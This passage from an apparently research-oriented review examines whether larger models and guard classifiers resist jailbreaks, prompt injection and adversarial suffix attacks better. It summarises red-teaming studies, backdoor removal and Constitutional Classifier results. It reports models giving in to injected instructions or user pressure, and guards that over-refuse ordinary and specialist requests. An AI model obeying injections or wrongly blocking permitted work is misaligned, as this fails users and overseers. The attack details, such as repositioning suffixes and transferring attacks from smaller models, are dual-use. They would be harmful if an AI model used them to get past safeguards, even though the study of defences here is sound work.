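The smallest Gemma model looks the most robust, scoring the same with and without pressure, but it may have ignored the user because it ignored most of the prompt. A model that always answered "high" would do almost as well, since 53.9% of the claims had that label. Slightly larger models could apparently follow the user's request but not judge when to refuse it. Resistance improved in models larger than these, but even Qwen2.5-32B was wrong most of the time.

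Supporting evidence helped some models. When Qwen2.5-32B could also read the assessment's evidence and its explanation of the confidence rating, it was right 66.5% of the time under the same pressure. The prompts directly asked for the wrong label, so the test measures obedience as well as persuasion. It also covers only one subject and a single message from the user, whereas real manipulators can keep trying.

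### What extra reasoning adds

Many recent models can write out private reasoning before they answer, and an operator can let them reason for longer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the reasoning allowance from 100 to 16,000 tokens in 12 open models. The table shows some of their results alongside those from the web agents, with higher figures meaning more resistance.

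| Study and model | What counts as resistance | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, QwQ-32B | Ignoring an injected instruction | about 35% | about 75% |
| Wu and colleagues, QwQ-32B | Keeping a secret from the prompt | about 60% | about 80% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Refusing a harmful request | about 70% | about 70% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Buying the best product | 51.7% | 90.0% |
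| Cuvin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Avoiding a dark pattern | 62.4% | 28.8% |

Wu and colleagues think reasoning helped against injections because their prompts explicitly told the models to ignore instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave them more chance to notice and apply that rule. Harmful requests are often ambiguous, so there may be no clear rule to apply. OpenAI had earlier found the same contrast in its own models.

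The Gemini result has the same problem as the small Qwen model's. With the least reasoning, Gemini completed only 16.4% of its tasks, and in at least 46% of attempts it neither succeeded nor fell for the trick. With the most reasoning, nearly every attempt could have ended in one of those two outcomes. Still, Cuvin and colleagues describe a case in which longer reasoning seemed to cause the mistake. With a small reasoning allowance, Gemini dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing". With a large one, it closed the pop-up but later treated the advertisement as a clue that the product was good.

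Evidence from attacks written by people is also mixed. Bazinska and colleagues found that reasoning made most models more secure but made two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, less secure. In the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all, and the organisers called the evidence inconclusive. The later competition switched reasoning off for most models. When its organisers reran the successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. This difference may understate the benefit of reasoning, because the set included attacks that had already worked on the version with reasoning.

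Longer reasoning can also create a new weakness if outsiders can read it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, as one 14-billion-parameter model was allowed to reason for longer, its reasoning went from being free of the injected task in about 90% of cases to below 20%. The final answers did not necessarily obey the injection, but a secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked.

Fast guards that answer with a single token have no time for this defence, though a slower guard later in a cascade might.

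### A theorem about capacity

In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) proved a link between robustness and capacity in a simplified setting for in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Each task is a linear regression. The prompt contains N examples of inputs with their outputs, and the model has to predict the output for a new input.

An adversary can change the mix of tasks that the model faces, but only by a limited amount ρ. The researchers measure the change by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move probability to turn the old mix into the new one. The worst average error is then at most

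usual error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a small term of order 1/N

where d is the number of values in each input, m is the width of the model's attention heads, which represents its capacity, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. The first penalty shrinks as capacity grows. While that penalty dominates, the change that the model is sure to tolerate grows with √m, so doubling it takes four times the capacity. More examples reduce the second penalty.

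The proof makes strong assumptions: the model has a single layer with a simplified "linear" form of attention, training has found the best possible solution, and the tasks follow Gaussian distributions. The benefit of capacity also comes from an assumption about how the model's sensitivity shrinks as m grows. The formula is an upper limit on error, so it gives larger models a better guarantee but doesn't show that smaller ones fail.

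Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters. They put worked examples in the prompt, mislabeled some of them, and estimated what share of the labels could be wrong before a model's accuracy fell below 70%. With eight examples, that share rose from 44% for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 59% for the one with 3 billion. With four examples, however, it was slightly higher for the 3-billion model (60%) than for the 7-billion one (57%).

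Tolerances above 50% are hard to interpret. If most of the labels are wrong and the model still answers correctly, it is probably relying on what it already knew and not on the examples. The researchers also report that models have to be competent at the task before they can be robust, but their measure partly guarantees this, since it assigns no tolerance to a model that scores below 70% with correct labels. They did not test prompts that a real attacker might write, so neither the theorem nor the experiment settles whether large models resist manipulation better.

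### Why the studies disagree

Whether larger models are harder to manipulate depends partly on which abilities the target needs to resist the attack. An agent in a biased shop has to keep searching and compare many products, which more capable models do better. An agent that reads an injected instruction has to recognise that the instruction does not come from its user. Being better at following instructions may help or hurt there, depending on which instructions the model has learned to prioritise.

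Differences in training also hide any effect of size when researchers compare models from different families. To reduce the effect of incompetence, *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compares only models that got at least 90% of the harmless versions of its tasks right. Injections succeeded 47.0% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, 42.5% against Qwen2.5-14B, which ran in a compressed form, and only 27.1% against Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the family made a much bigger difference than doubling the size. Larger models can even be easier to manipulate. In a series of models that score text, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that inserted sentences fooled the larger ones more often.

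*INFUSE* (2026), a test of prompt injection, found that larger Llama and Gemma models were more robust than smaller ones, but that size did not consistently predict robustness across all the models. The attacks also depended on the software around the model. Only about 22% of successful attacks still worked when moved to different agent software, so a ranking of models in one system may not hold in another.

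An agent that cannot operate a checkout page cannot be manipulated into buying the wrong product, but incompetence does not protect a small guard in this way. The climate test is closer to a guard's job because the model only has to choose a label. In that test, most of the small models that could follow the user's request gave in to it.

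## What security training does for models of different sizes

Researchers can separate the effect of size from that of training by attacking every size of model in a family built to the same recipe, giving each the same kind of security training, and attacking again. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using models whose sizes span three orders of magnitude. Most of their targets were classifiers, so the results are more directly relevant to guard models than tests of chat models and agents are.

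### The classifiers and the attacks

The main targets came from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels. The resulting classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers trained each on 20,000 examples of a task and repeated some of the work with Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family.

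The table shows the six tasks, with the lowest accuracy that the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers reached before any attack.

| Task | What the classifier decides | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two strings are identical | 99.5% | 99.5% |
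| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | Which of two AI conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two AI conversations is less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% |

The attack success rate in this study is the share of correctly classified examples that the classifier gets wrong once the attack is added. Howe and colleagues left out examples it already got wrong because those errors could reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. Small models make more of these errors, so counting them would have made small models look easier to attack than they are.

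The study's success rate counts both attacks that make spam look legitimate and attacks that make legitimate mail look like spam. Someone trying to get past a guard model only wants to make harmful text look safe, so the relevant rate for a guard could be higher or lower.

Every attack adds a short string of tokens to the text. RandomToken adds ten random tokens, checks whether the label has changed, and tries again if it has not. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a stronger, white-box attack. It shortlists promising token swaps using the classifier's own gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the error. It then tests 128 of the swaps, keeps the best, and repeats. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, without using gradients. The resulting strings look like gibberish. One string added to a business email began "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched".

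These attackers are search procedures with no general intelligence. They have computing power, and GCG also has full access to the target, but they cannot analyze why an attempt failed or devise a different kind of attack. The study therefore tests how a defender's size and training affect its resistance to persistence and access, not to a much more capable attacker.

### Size without security training

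Before security training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on WordLength. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones resisted better on Harmless but not on Spam.

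Part of this unevenness is luck. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early account of the same project, compared copies of the same model saved at slightly different points near the end of its original training. The choice of copy and the randomness in later training sometimes changed robustness more than a tenfold change in size did. An operator who picks a guard because it is twice as large as another may therefore gain no robustness.

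The attacker's side was more predictable. If κ is the computing power spent on the attack and ρ is the success rate, the results roughly follow

logit(ρ) = a × log(κ) + b

so each doubling of κ multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Panfilov and colleagues found a similar straight line with the capability gap in place of computing power. Larger Pythia models usually started out harder to break and often had a smaller a, which means that extra computing power helped the attacker less. There were exceptions. With BEAST on the Spam task, extra computing power helped more against larger models.

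*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), a later study of chat models, suggests that the benefit of size depends on the attack. It tested attacks on three Qwen2.5 models. When size rose from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, GCG's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. The rate for JailBroken, a set of simple ready-made disguises such as role play and encoded text, fell only from 99% to 94%. The computing power needed to succeed on half of the requests rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for JailBroken.

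Most of that 20-fold rise comes from how GCG works. Each step runs the target more than a hundred times, and the largest target was about 15 times the size of the smallest, so each step took roughly 15 times as much compute. The number of steps needed rose much less. The target's size makes little difference to someone who pastes in a disguise from the internet.

### The adversarial training loop

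Adversarial training is to a model roughly what simulated phishing emails are to office staff: the defender practises on attacks and learns the right response. Howe and colleagues started with the classifiers described above and an empty pool of attacked examples, then repeated these steps:

1. Attack 200 examples from the training data, aiming the attack at the current version of the classifier.
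2. Add the attacked examples to the pool, each with its correct label.
3. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the original clean data. The first round uses 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones. From the fourth round on, the mix is 800 attacked and 200 clean, and the draw favours attacks that are recent or that the classifier finds difficult.
4. Train the classifier on those 1,000 examples.
5. Save a copy for testing, then begin the next round.

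Each round attacks the newest version of the classifier, so it trains on attacks against the weaknesses it still has. An attack of fixed strength would soon stop finding weaknesses, so the researchers increased GCG from 8 steps to 64 during training. The clean examples keep the classifier from forgetting its original task.

Each round of training takes more compute for a larger model, so the researchers gave the smallest Pythia model 60 rounds and the largest five to keep the total compute similar. They then tested the saved copies on 500 new examples, running GCG for up to 128 steps, twice as many as in training.

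Accuracy on clean examples stayed about the same or improved, so the classifiers had not become robust by treating everything as suspicious, as Llama 2 may have. But clean accuracy is a loose check for a guard. A spam classifier that is 98% or 99% accurate misclassifies one or two examples in a hundred, whereas Cunningham and colleagues set their guard to refuse only one ordinary conversation in a thousand. Howe and colleagues did not test whether robustness holds at a threshold that strict.

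### Fewer examples but more computing power

On several tasks, five rounds of security training cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, including the one with 7.6 million parameters.

In the project's early account, small models levelled off at a higher attack success rate than large ones, but they had not received the same total computing power. With many more rounds of training, the small models reached a low rate too. A small classifier can therefore become robust to an attack that the developer knows about and can generate in bulk.

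Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of security training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computing power in total, because each round used more.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put numbers on this trade-off by reanalysing the published data, with an analysis plan registered in advance. The target was a GCG success rate of 10% or less that lasted until the next test, with clean accuracy within two percentage points of where it began. If N is the number of parameters, Canale models the computing power needed to reach the target as

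B = a × N^α

An α of 1 would mean that a model ten times larger needs ten times the computing power. The table shows the estimates for Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

| Task | α | 95% interval | Extra computing power for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
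| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

On Spam, the number of training examples needed fell with model size N as N^−0.42, so a model ten times larger needed about 38% as many. The original training of a Pythia model takes computing power in proportion to its size. Security training took about 0.3% of that amount for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. The largest model's security training still took about 33 times as much computing power as the smallest's.

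Whether it matters more to save computing power or training examples depends on where the attacks come from. If software can generate them, as GCG does, computing power is the main expense and a small guard is good value. If people have to write them, each example may take an expert hours, so the larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples matters more. The early account of the project called the advantage of size in that case "profound".

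Canale's exponents may be too low. The smallest models trained for many more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which probably inflated the amount of training they seemed to need. The four smallest models shared a schedule, but their estimate of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show whether the other exponents are too low. α may also rise at larger sizes, though the evidence falls just short of statistical significance. If so, the savings from scale would shrink as models grow.

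### Attacks that training left out

Developers cannot train a guard on attacks that nobody has invented yet, so Howe and colleagues tested their trained classifiers on attacks that differed to varying degrees from those used in training.

| Training attack | Test attack | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, at the end of the text | The same, run for twice as many steps | Stayed robust | Stayed robust |
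| GCG, at the end | BEAST, at the end | Became robust | Became robust |
| GCG, at the end | GCG, 90% of the way through the text | Improved slowly or stopped improving | Kept most of their robustness |
| GCG, at the end | GCG, at the beginning | Little reliable protection | Little reliable protection |
| RandomToken, at the end | GCG, at the end | Success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% | Gained less |

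Size mattered most when the string's position changed. Larger classifiers apparently learned something like "ignore the gibberish", while smaller ones learned something closer to "ignore the last few tokens". Task difficulty also mattered. The half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model handled the shifted string on Spam but not on Harmless, the task most like a guardrail model's.

Models of all sizes failed to resist the attack reliably when the string moved from the end of the text to the beginning. The researchers ran this test only once per model because it took so much computing power. The failure is still striking, because the attack used the same algorithm and the same kind of gibberish, and a person would immediately recognise it as the same trick. A capable attacker who learned that a guard had trained only on strings at the end could easily think to try the beginning.

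Training on a weak attack such as RandomToken also gives limited protection against a stronger one such as GCG. The early account reported that only larger models became better at resisting GCG after this training, but the final study found that smaller models gained more. The early test used a much weaker version of GCG, which may explain the reversal. The difference hardly matters to a defender, because in Canale's reanalysis, training on RandomToken never brought GCG's success rate down to 10% at any model size, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

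Canale's own experiments gave a similar result for a different weakness, a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model give a fixed hostile reply. The experiments used Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. When it did not, 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. The design probably made removal harder than usual, because the training could counteract the part of the model that held the backdoor but not change it. Even so, whether the training included the trigger mattered far more than model size.

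Safety training can make an unfamiliar attack work better. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training on attacks written in ordinary language. The success rate of PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request after each refusal, fell from 98% to 75%. But the success rate of GCG, which uses gibberish text, rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute this rise to the mismatch between GCG's text and the fluent attacks used in training. The extra training also protected against requests on some subjects better than others, and requests about cybercrime yielded more harmful answers per unit of the attacker's computing power than before.

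Later training for other purposes can also undo some of the protection. In Tulu 3, a family of models all with 8 billion parameters, the JailBroken attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of training on example conversations, 67% after a stage that used people's preferences, and 90% after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

The best remedy may be to train models against several types of attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found that training against one type often gave little protection against others. For example, training against swapped words did not protect well against inserted sentences. Combining several kinds of adversarial training gave strong protection, sometimes better than training only on the attack being tested. It also improved the models' ordinary performance.

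### The offence-defence slope

Extra computing power helps both sides, which raises the question of who gains more when both spend more. For each model size, Howe and colleagues worked out how much computing power GCG needed for a 2% success rate on Spam after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results lie close to a straight line. In other words,

A = c × D^s

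where D is the defender's computing power, A is the attacker's, and s is the slope of the line. If s is 1, doubling the defence doubles the cost of the attack. The slope was below 1 at every size, so the defender has to increase its spending faster than the attacker to keep the success rate at 2%.

This example uses a made-up slope of 0.8. If the defender doubles its computing power, the attacker needs 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as much as before to succeed as often. If the defender uses ten times as much, the attacker needs about 6.3 times as much. To force the attacker to double its computing power, the defender has to multiply its own by about 2.4. Each time this happens, the defender's computing power rises a little relative to the attacker's.

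The slope was worse for the defender when the attack was unfamiliar, because training against one attack adds less to the compute needed for a different one. The slope also depends on the details of the experiment. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), a talk on earlier results, Adam Gleave, a senior member of the team, said that a defender could double the compute an attacker needed by doubling its own. In the results Howe and colleagues published in 2025, this no longer held for any model size.

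A slope also leaves out the two sides' starting points, which differ enormously. The defence in these tests used between 0.01% and 1% of the computing power that went into the model's original training. The attack used between a millionth and a hundred-millionth of it for each example. If the defence used 0.1% and the attack a ten-millionth, round numbers from the middle of those ranges, the attacker could attack 10,000 examples with the computing power used for the defence and, at a 2% success rate, expect 200 successes. This comparison is a little unfair to the defender, who trains the model once to protect it against every attacker. But a spammer who does not care which email gets through needs only one success, which would take about a two-hundredth of the computing power used for the defence.

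### Whether larger models will favour the defender

Howe and colleagues still think defence could win in the long run, because of the line's height, c, rather than its slope. When attack and defence compute were each measured as a share of the compute originally used to train the model, the lines for larger models were higher, so an attacker needed a larger share to overcome the same share of defence. If developers keep making models larger and the lines keep rising, attacking a model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

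Canale's results support half of this argument, because the share of computing power a defender needs fell as models grew, at least up to 2.6 billion parameters. But Canale fixed the number of attack steps, so the reanalysis does not show what happens when attackers also use more computing power.

The extrapolation also assumes that attackers will run the same attack directly on the large model, but they may be able to develop it on a smaller one. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and then tried the resulting strings on Qwen3-8B. The strings worked on 15% of requests and took a small fraction of the compute needed to attack the larger model directly. The success rate then levelled off, so transferred attacks have limits, but they weaken the link between a model's size and the compute needed to break it.

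Another assumption is that the stakes stay the same. Gleave argued in the 2024 talk that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, so the balance stays roughly the same. Gleave has since become more hopeful about defence, though for reasons other than size. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (2026), which introduces an interview with Gleave, attributes their optimism to newer ways of monitoring a model's reasoning and internal states, and to the strong safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic now use against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, could still find jailbreaks that worked across whole subjects, such as cybersecurity, on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok for a few hundred dollars each.

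Even if the extrapolation is right, small guards would not benefit much. A guard that has to stay cheap and fast cannot be made larger to reach the higher lines. Its developer can spend heavily on training because each round is so cheap at that size, but the slope means that every further increase in the attacker's costs requires a larger increase in training.

### Other ways to spend on defence

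A small linear probe can benefit from the size of the model it protects because it reads that model's activations. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), from Anthropic, trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples for each model. The lowest error a probe could reach fell as a power law in the size of the model it read, and additional examples helped more when that model was larger. This matches the finding that larger classifiers learn more from each example. But the laws were measured on ordinary test data and might not hold against an attacker who is trying to fool the probe.

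Defenders can also use more computing power at answer time by letting the model reason for longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this against strong attacks, including ones that use gradients, and found that the extra computing power protected a model more if training had already made it robust. A model needed to have learned to apply a security rule under attack, not just to have been given one. This suggests giving adversarial training to both the small model at the front of a cascade of guards and the slower one that handles borderline cases.

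## Small classifiers that guard larger models under human attack

Howe and colleagues attacked their classifiers with search procedures, which, unlike people, cannot work out why an attempt failed. Anthropic has paid people to attack the guard models it calls Constitutional Classifiers and has published results for several versions. The guard in the earliest human test was as large as the model it protected, but later guards were much smaller.

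### Training a guard from written rules

A Constitutional Classifier starts from a "constitution", a list of written rules about which subjects the guard should block and which it should allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training data as follows:

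1. A language model that Anthropic has trained to help with any request writes questions covering the categories on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filters out any accidental refusals.
3. Automated tools translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples without changing their meaning. For some versions, a model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of known ones.
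4. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless conversations.
5. They train an existing Claude model to label all of these examples correctly.

This method produces attack examples in bulk without paying experts to write each one. This suits a small guard, which needs more examples than a large one does. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data.

Adding training examples generated from the list of harmless subjects improved robustness by more than 40%, even though all versions trained on the same pool of ordinary conversations. A guard trained without harmless questions close to the forbidden subject gives those questions high scores too, so the operator has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and more attacks get through.

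Guards worked best when they were built from a model that had only been pretrained on text. Models that Anthropic had already trained to be safe made worse guards, perhaps because they had learned a broader idea of harm than the one in the constitution.

### The first human test

The first version that Anthropic opened to a large group of human attackers was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with trained versions of the same model, so the guard was not weaker than the model it protected. The researchers had also tuned the prototype to favour robustness so heavily that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

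Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. Each tried to find a single strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which of their answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

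None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. At that standard, nine reports answered more than six questions. More than 30 answered the easiest question, and only four answered the hardest. No report answered more than five questions in as much detail as an unguarded model.

The researchers think many of the best reports exploited the grading more than any weakness in the guard, for example with very long answers that scored points without being very useful. If so, these counts exaggerate how much harmful help the attackers got. But blocking attacks is much easier for a guard that refuses nearly half of ordinary traffic than for one people could actually use.

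The researchers replayed a tenth of the attackers' prompts against different versions of the system and found that the guards provided nearly all the protection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training gave a successful answer only 16% of the time, probably because attackers had altered the questions so much to get past the guard. Ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input guard reduced it to 2%, and adding the output guard as well reduced it to 0.5%.

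Partial answers could still be dangerous, so Sharma and colleagues estimated how much they would help a novice with a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assumed a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. Based on the best attacker's results, they assumed that 60% of answers would be detailed and 40% partial. The chance of completing each step is then

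0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77

and the chance of completing all 50 is 0.77^50, or about two in a million. With an unguarded model it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The guard therefore makes success about 36,000 times less likely.

That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a failed step ends the process. If the novice could notice mistakes and ask again, raising the chance of success at each step from 77% to 90%, the guard would reduce the overall chance of success only about 15-fold. The researchers call the model illustrative.

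### A smaller guard that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, to protect an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on jailbreaks that software had assembled from known and new techniques, including kinds absent from the guard's training.

The guard reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It increased the computation needed to run the protected model by 23.7%.

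The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a guard with no special training. They gave it written instructions, and in some versions also let it reason step by step or showed it 32 worked examples. The smaller Haiku guard stopped more jailbreaks than any of these versions, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less. Specialised training helped more here than the larger model's general ability.

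But the attacks in this comparison were a fixed set that nobody adapted to the Haiku guard. The comparison therefore shows that the guard generalised to unfamiliar attacks. It did not test whether the guard could withstand a person who kept trying.

The low refusal rate on ordinary traffic also understates the guard's errors on specialist questions. The guard wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. A working chemist would probably find it much more obstructive than the average user would.

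### Five sizes of classifier

To isolate the effect of size, Sharma and colleagues trained guards from models of five sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same amount of data and the same settings for each. Larger guards consistently caught more jailbreaks at the same false-positive limits.

Larger input guards also generalised better. Each guard was trained on some kinds of disguise but not others, and the gap in catch rate between familiar and held-out attacks shrank as guard size increased. Howe and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they moved their gibberish strings.

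Output guards unexpectedly did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. The researchers suggest two reasons. The unfamiliar disguises were in the prompts, which output guards do not read, so the answers themselves may have been familiar. Many of these attacks also made the protected model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

At the same level of robustness, larger guards also generally raised fewer false alarms on the specialist chemistry questions. Telling a legitimate advanced question from a dangerous one takes some knowledge of chemistry, so this supports the intuition that small guards do poorly on material too advanced for them.

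The series may understate how well small guards can do, because smaller models may need different training settings, more data or, as in the experiments by Howe and colleagues, more rounds of training to do their best. Sharma and colleagues also found that a Haiku guard of fixed size improved considerably with more training data, and generally improved when that data included more kinds of disguise. A developer who cannot afford a larger guard can make up some of the difference through training, though the study does not show how much. The attacks were again a fixed set, so the series cannot show whether small guards fall further behind as attackers become more capable.

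### Building the 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues changed the design in three steps and had people attack each version. They started with a newer implementation of the 2025 design, which had separate guards for prompts and answers.

A single classifier based on Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced the separate input and output guards. It was the existing input guard, now given the whole exchange to read, and it needed no special training. Attackers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often. Part of the improvement may have come from size, because the old output guard was smaller than Haiku.

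**Adding a small first stage.** The next version used a guard based on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, but only for traffic that a model about a third of its size had flagged as suspicious. This system used 5.4 times less computing power than the earlier single guard. Most of the saving came from the updated Haiku guard, which had a more efficient setup and by itself needed a third as much computing power as the earlier guard. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the new system's computing power because it processed all the traffic.

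**Replacing the first stage with a probe.** The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage, which removes nearly all of that stage's cost. It works like this:

1. As the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, processes the prompt and writes its answer, the probe takes the activations from every layer. It multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score.
2. The system keeps a running average of this score, so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm.
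3. If the average stays below a threshold, the answer continues. If it goes above the threshold, as happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the system sends the exchange to a guard based on Haiku 4.5.
4. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is too high.

The scores are logits, the same scale that Panfilov and colleagues used for exam results. The formula for combining them is

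final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

If the probe gives a score of 3 and the guard gives −1, for example, the final score is 1.2. A probe score that strongly suggests a problem can therefore outweigh a guard score that mildly suggests there is none.

### What the probe adds

A probe needs far less computation than other small guards. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

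The researchers had to adapt the training to answers that appear one word at a time. A harmful answer often begins harmlessly, but its label applies to the whole exchange. If every token counted equally, a probe that saw the same opening in both harmful and harmless answers would learn to give that opening a 50% chance of harm. To avoid this, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens and gave the averaged score at token t, written z_t, a weight in training of

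w_t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all the tokens)

Tokens that the probe scores as clearly harmful get a large weight, and those it scores as harmless get almost none. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm also gets a large weight, which matters because a single alarm stops the whole answer. The probe worked best with both changes.

The researchers compared three guards on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. They set each guard to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe, which read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, failed to flag a harmful answer in only about 1.4% of the exchanges. It did better than the smaller of the two separate guards and almost as well as the larger, which was based on Haiku 4.5.

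This is probably the paper's most important result about small guards. The smaller separate guard was a language model that had to interpret each exchange on its own. The probe has the fewest parameters of all the guards, but it did better with a simple weighted sum because the much larger model it protects had already processed the exchange.

A probe that reads the protected model's activations also weakens the argument that attackers can use codes the protected model understands and the guard does not. If the protected model has decoded a message, its activations may reveal what the message means. The theorem by Ball and colleagues does not rule this out, because it concerns fast guards that read only the prompt, and the probe keeps checking while the protected model works. No theorem guarantees that the probe will succeed, though, since a weighted sum of the activations has to be able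 to pick out the relevant information.

The probe and the separate guards also made different errors. The two separate guards' scores agreed with each other more closely than the probe's scores agreed with the Haiku guard's. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku guard caught more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two separate guards. An attacker has to find a prompt that both parts miss, which is harder if they have different weaknesses.

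Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, adds that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. That is plausible, but the comparison above cannot confirm it, because the attackers wrote their prompts against other systems. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate guards did.

### How strong the evidence of improvement is

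Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives their results, with 95% intervals calculated from their counts.

| System | Protected model | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts (95% interval) |
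|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) |
| Single guard reading the exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) |
| Probe with Haiku 4.5 guard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) |

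The fall in cost is large and clear. The fall in vulnerabilities is much less certain, because the counts are so small. For the final system, the upper end of the interval is the rate at which attackers would find one vulnerability or none only 2.5% of the time. If λ is the expected number of vulnerabilities, that means

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025

which gives λ = 5.57, or 0.028 per thousand attempts. At the lower end, attackers would find at least one vulnerability only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025. This gives λ = 0.025, or about 0.0001 per thousand.

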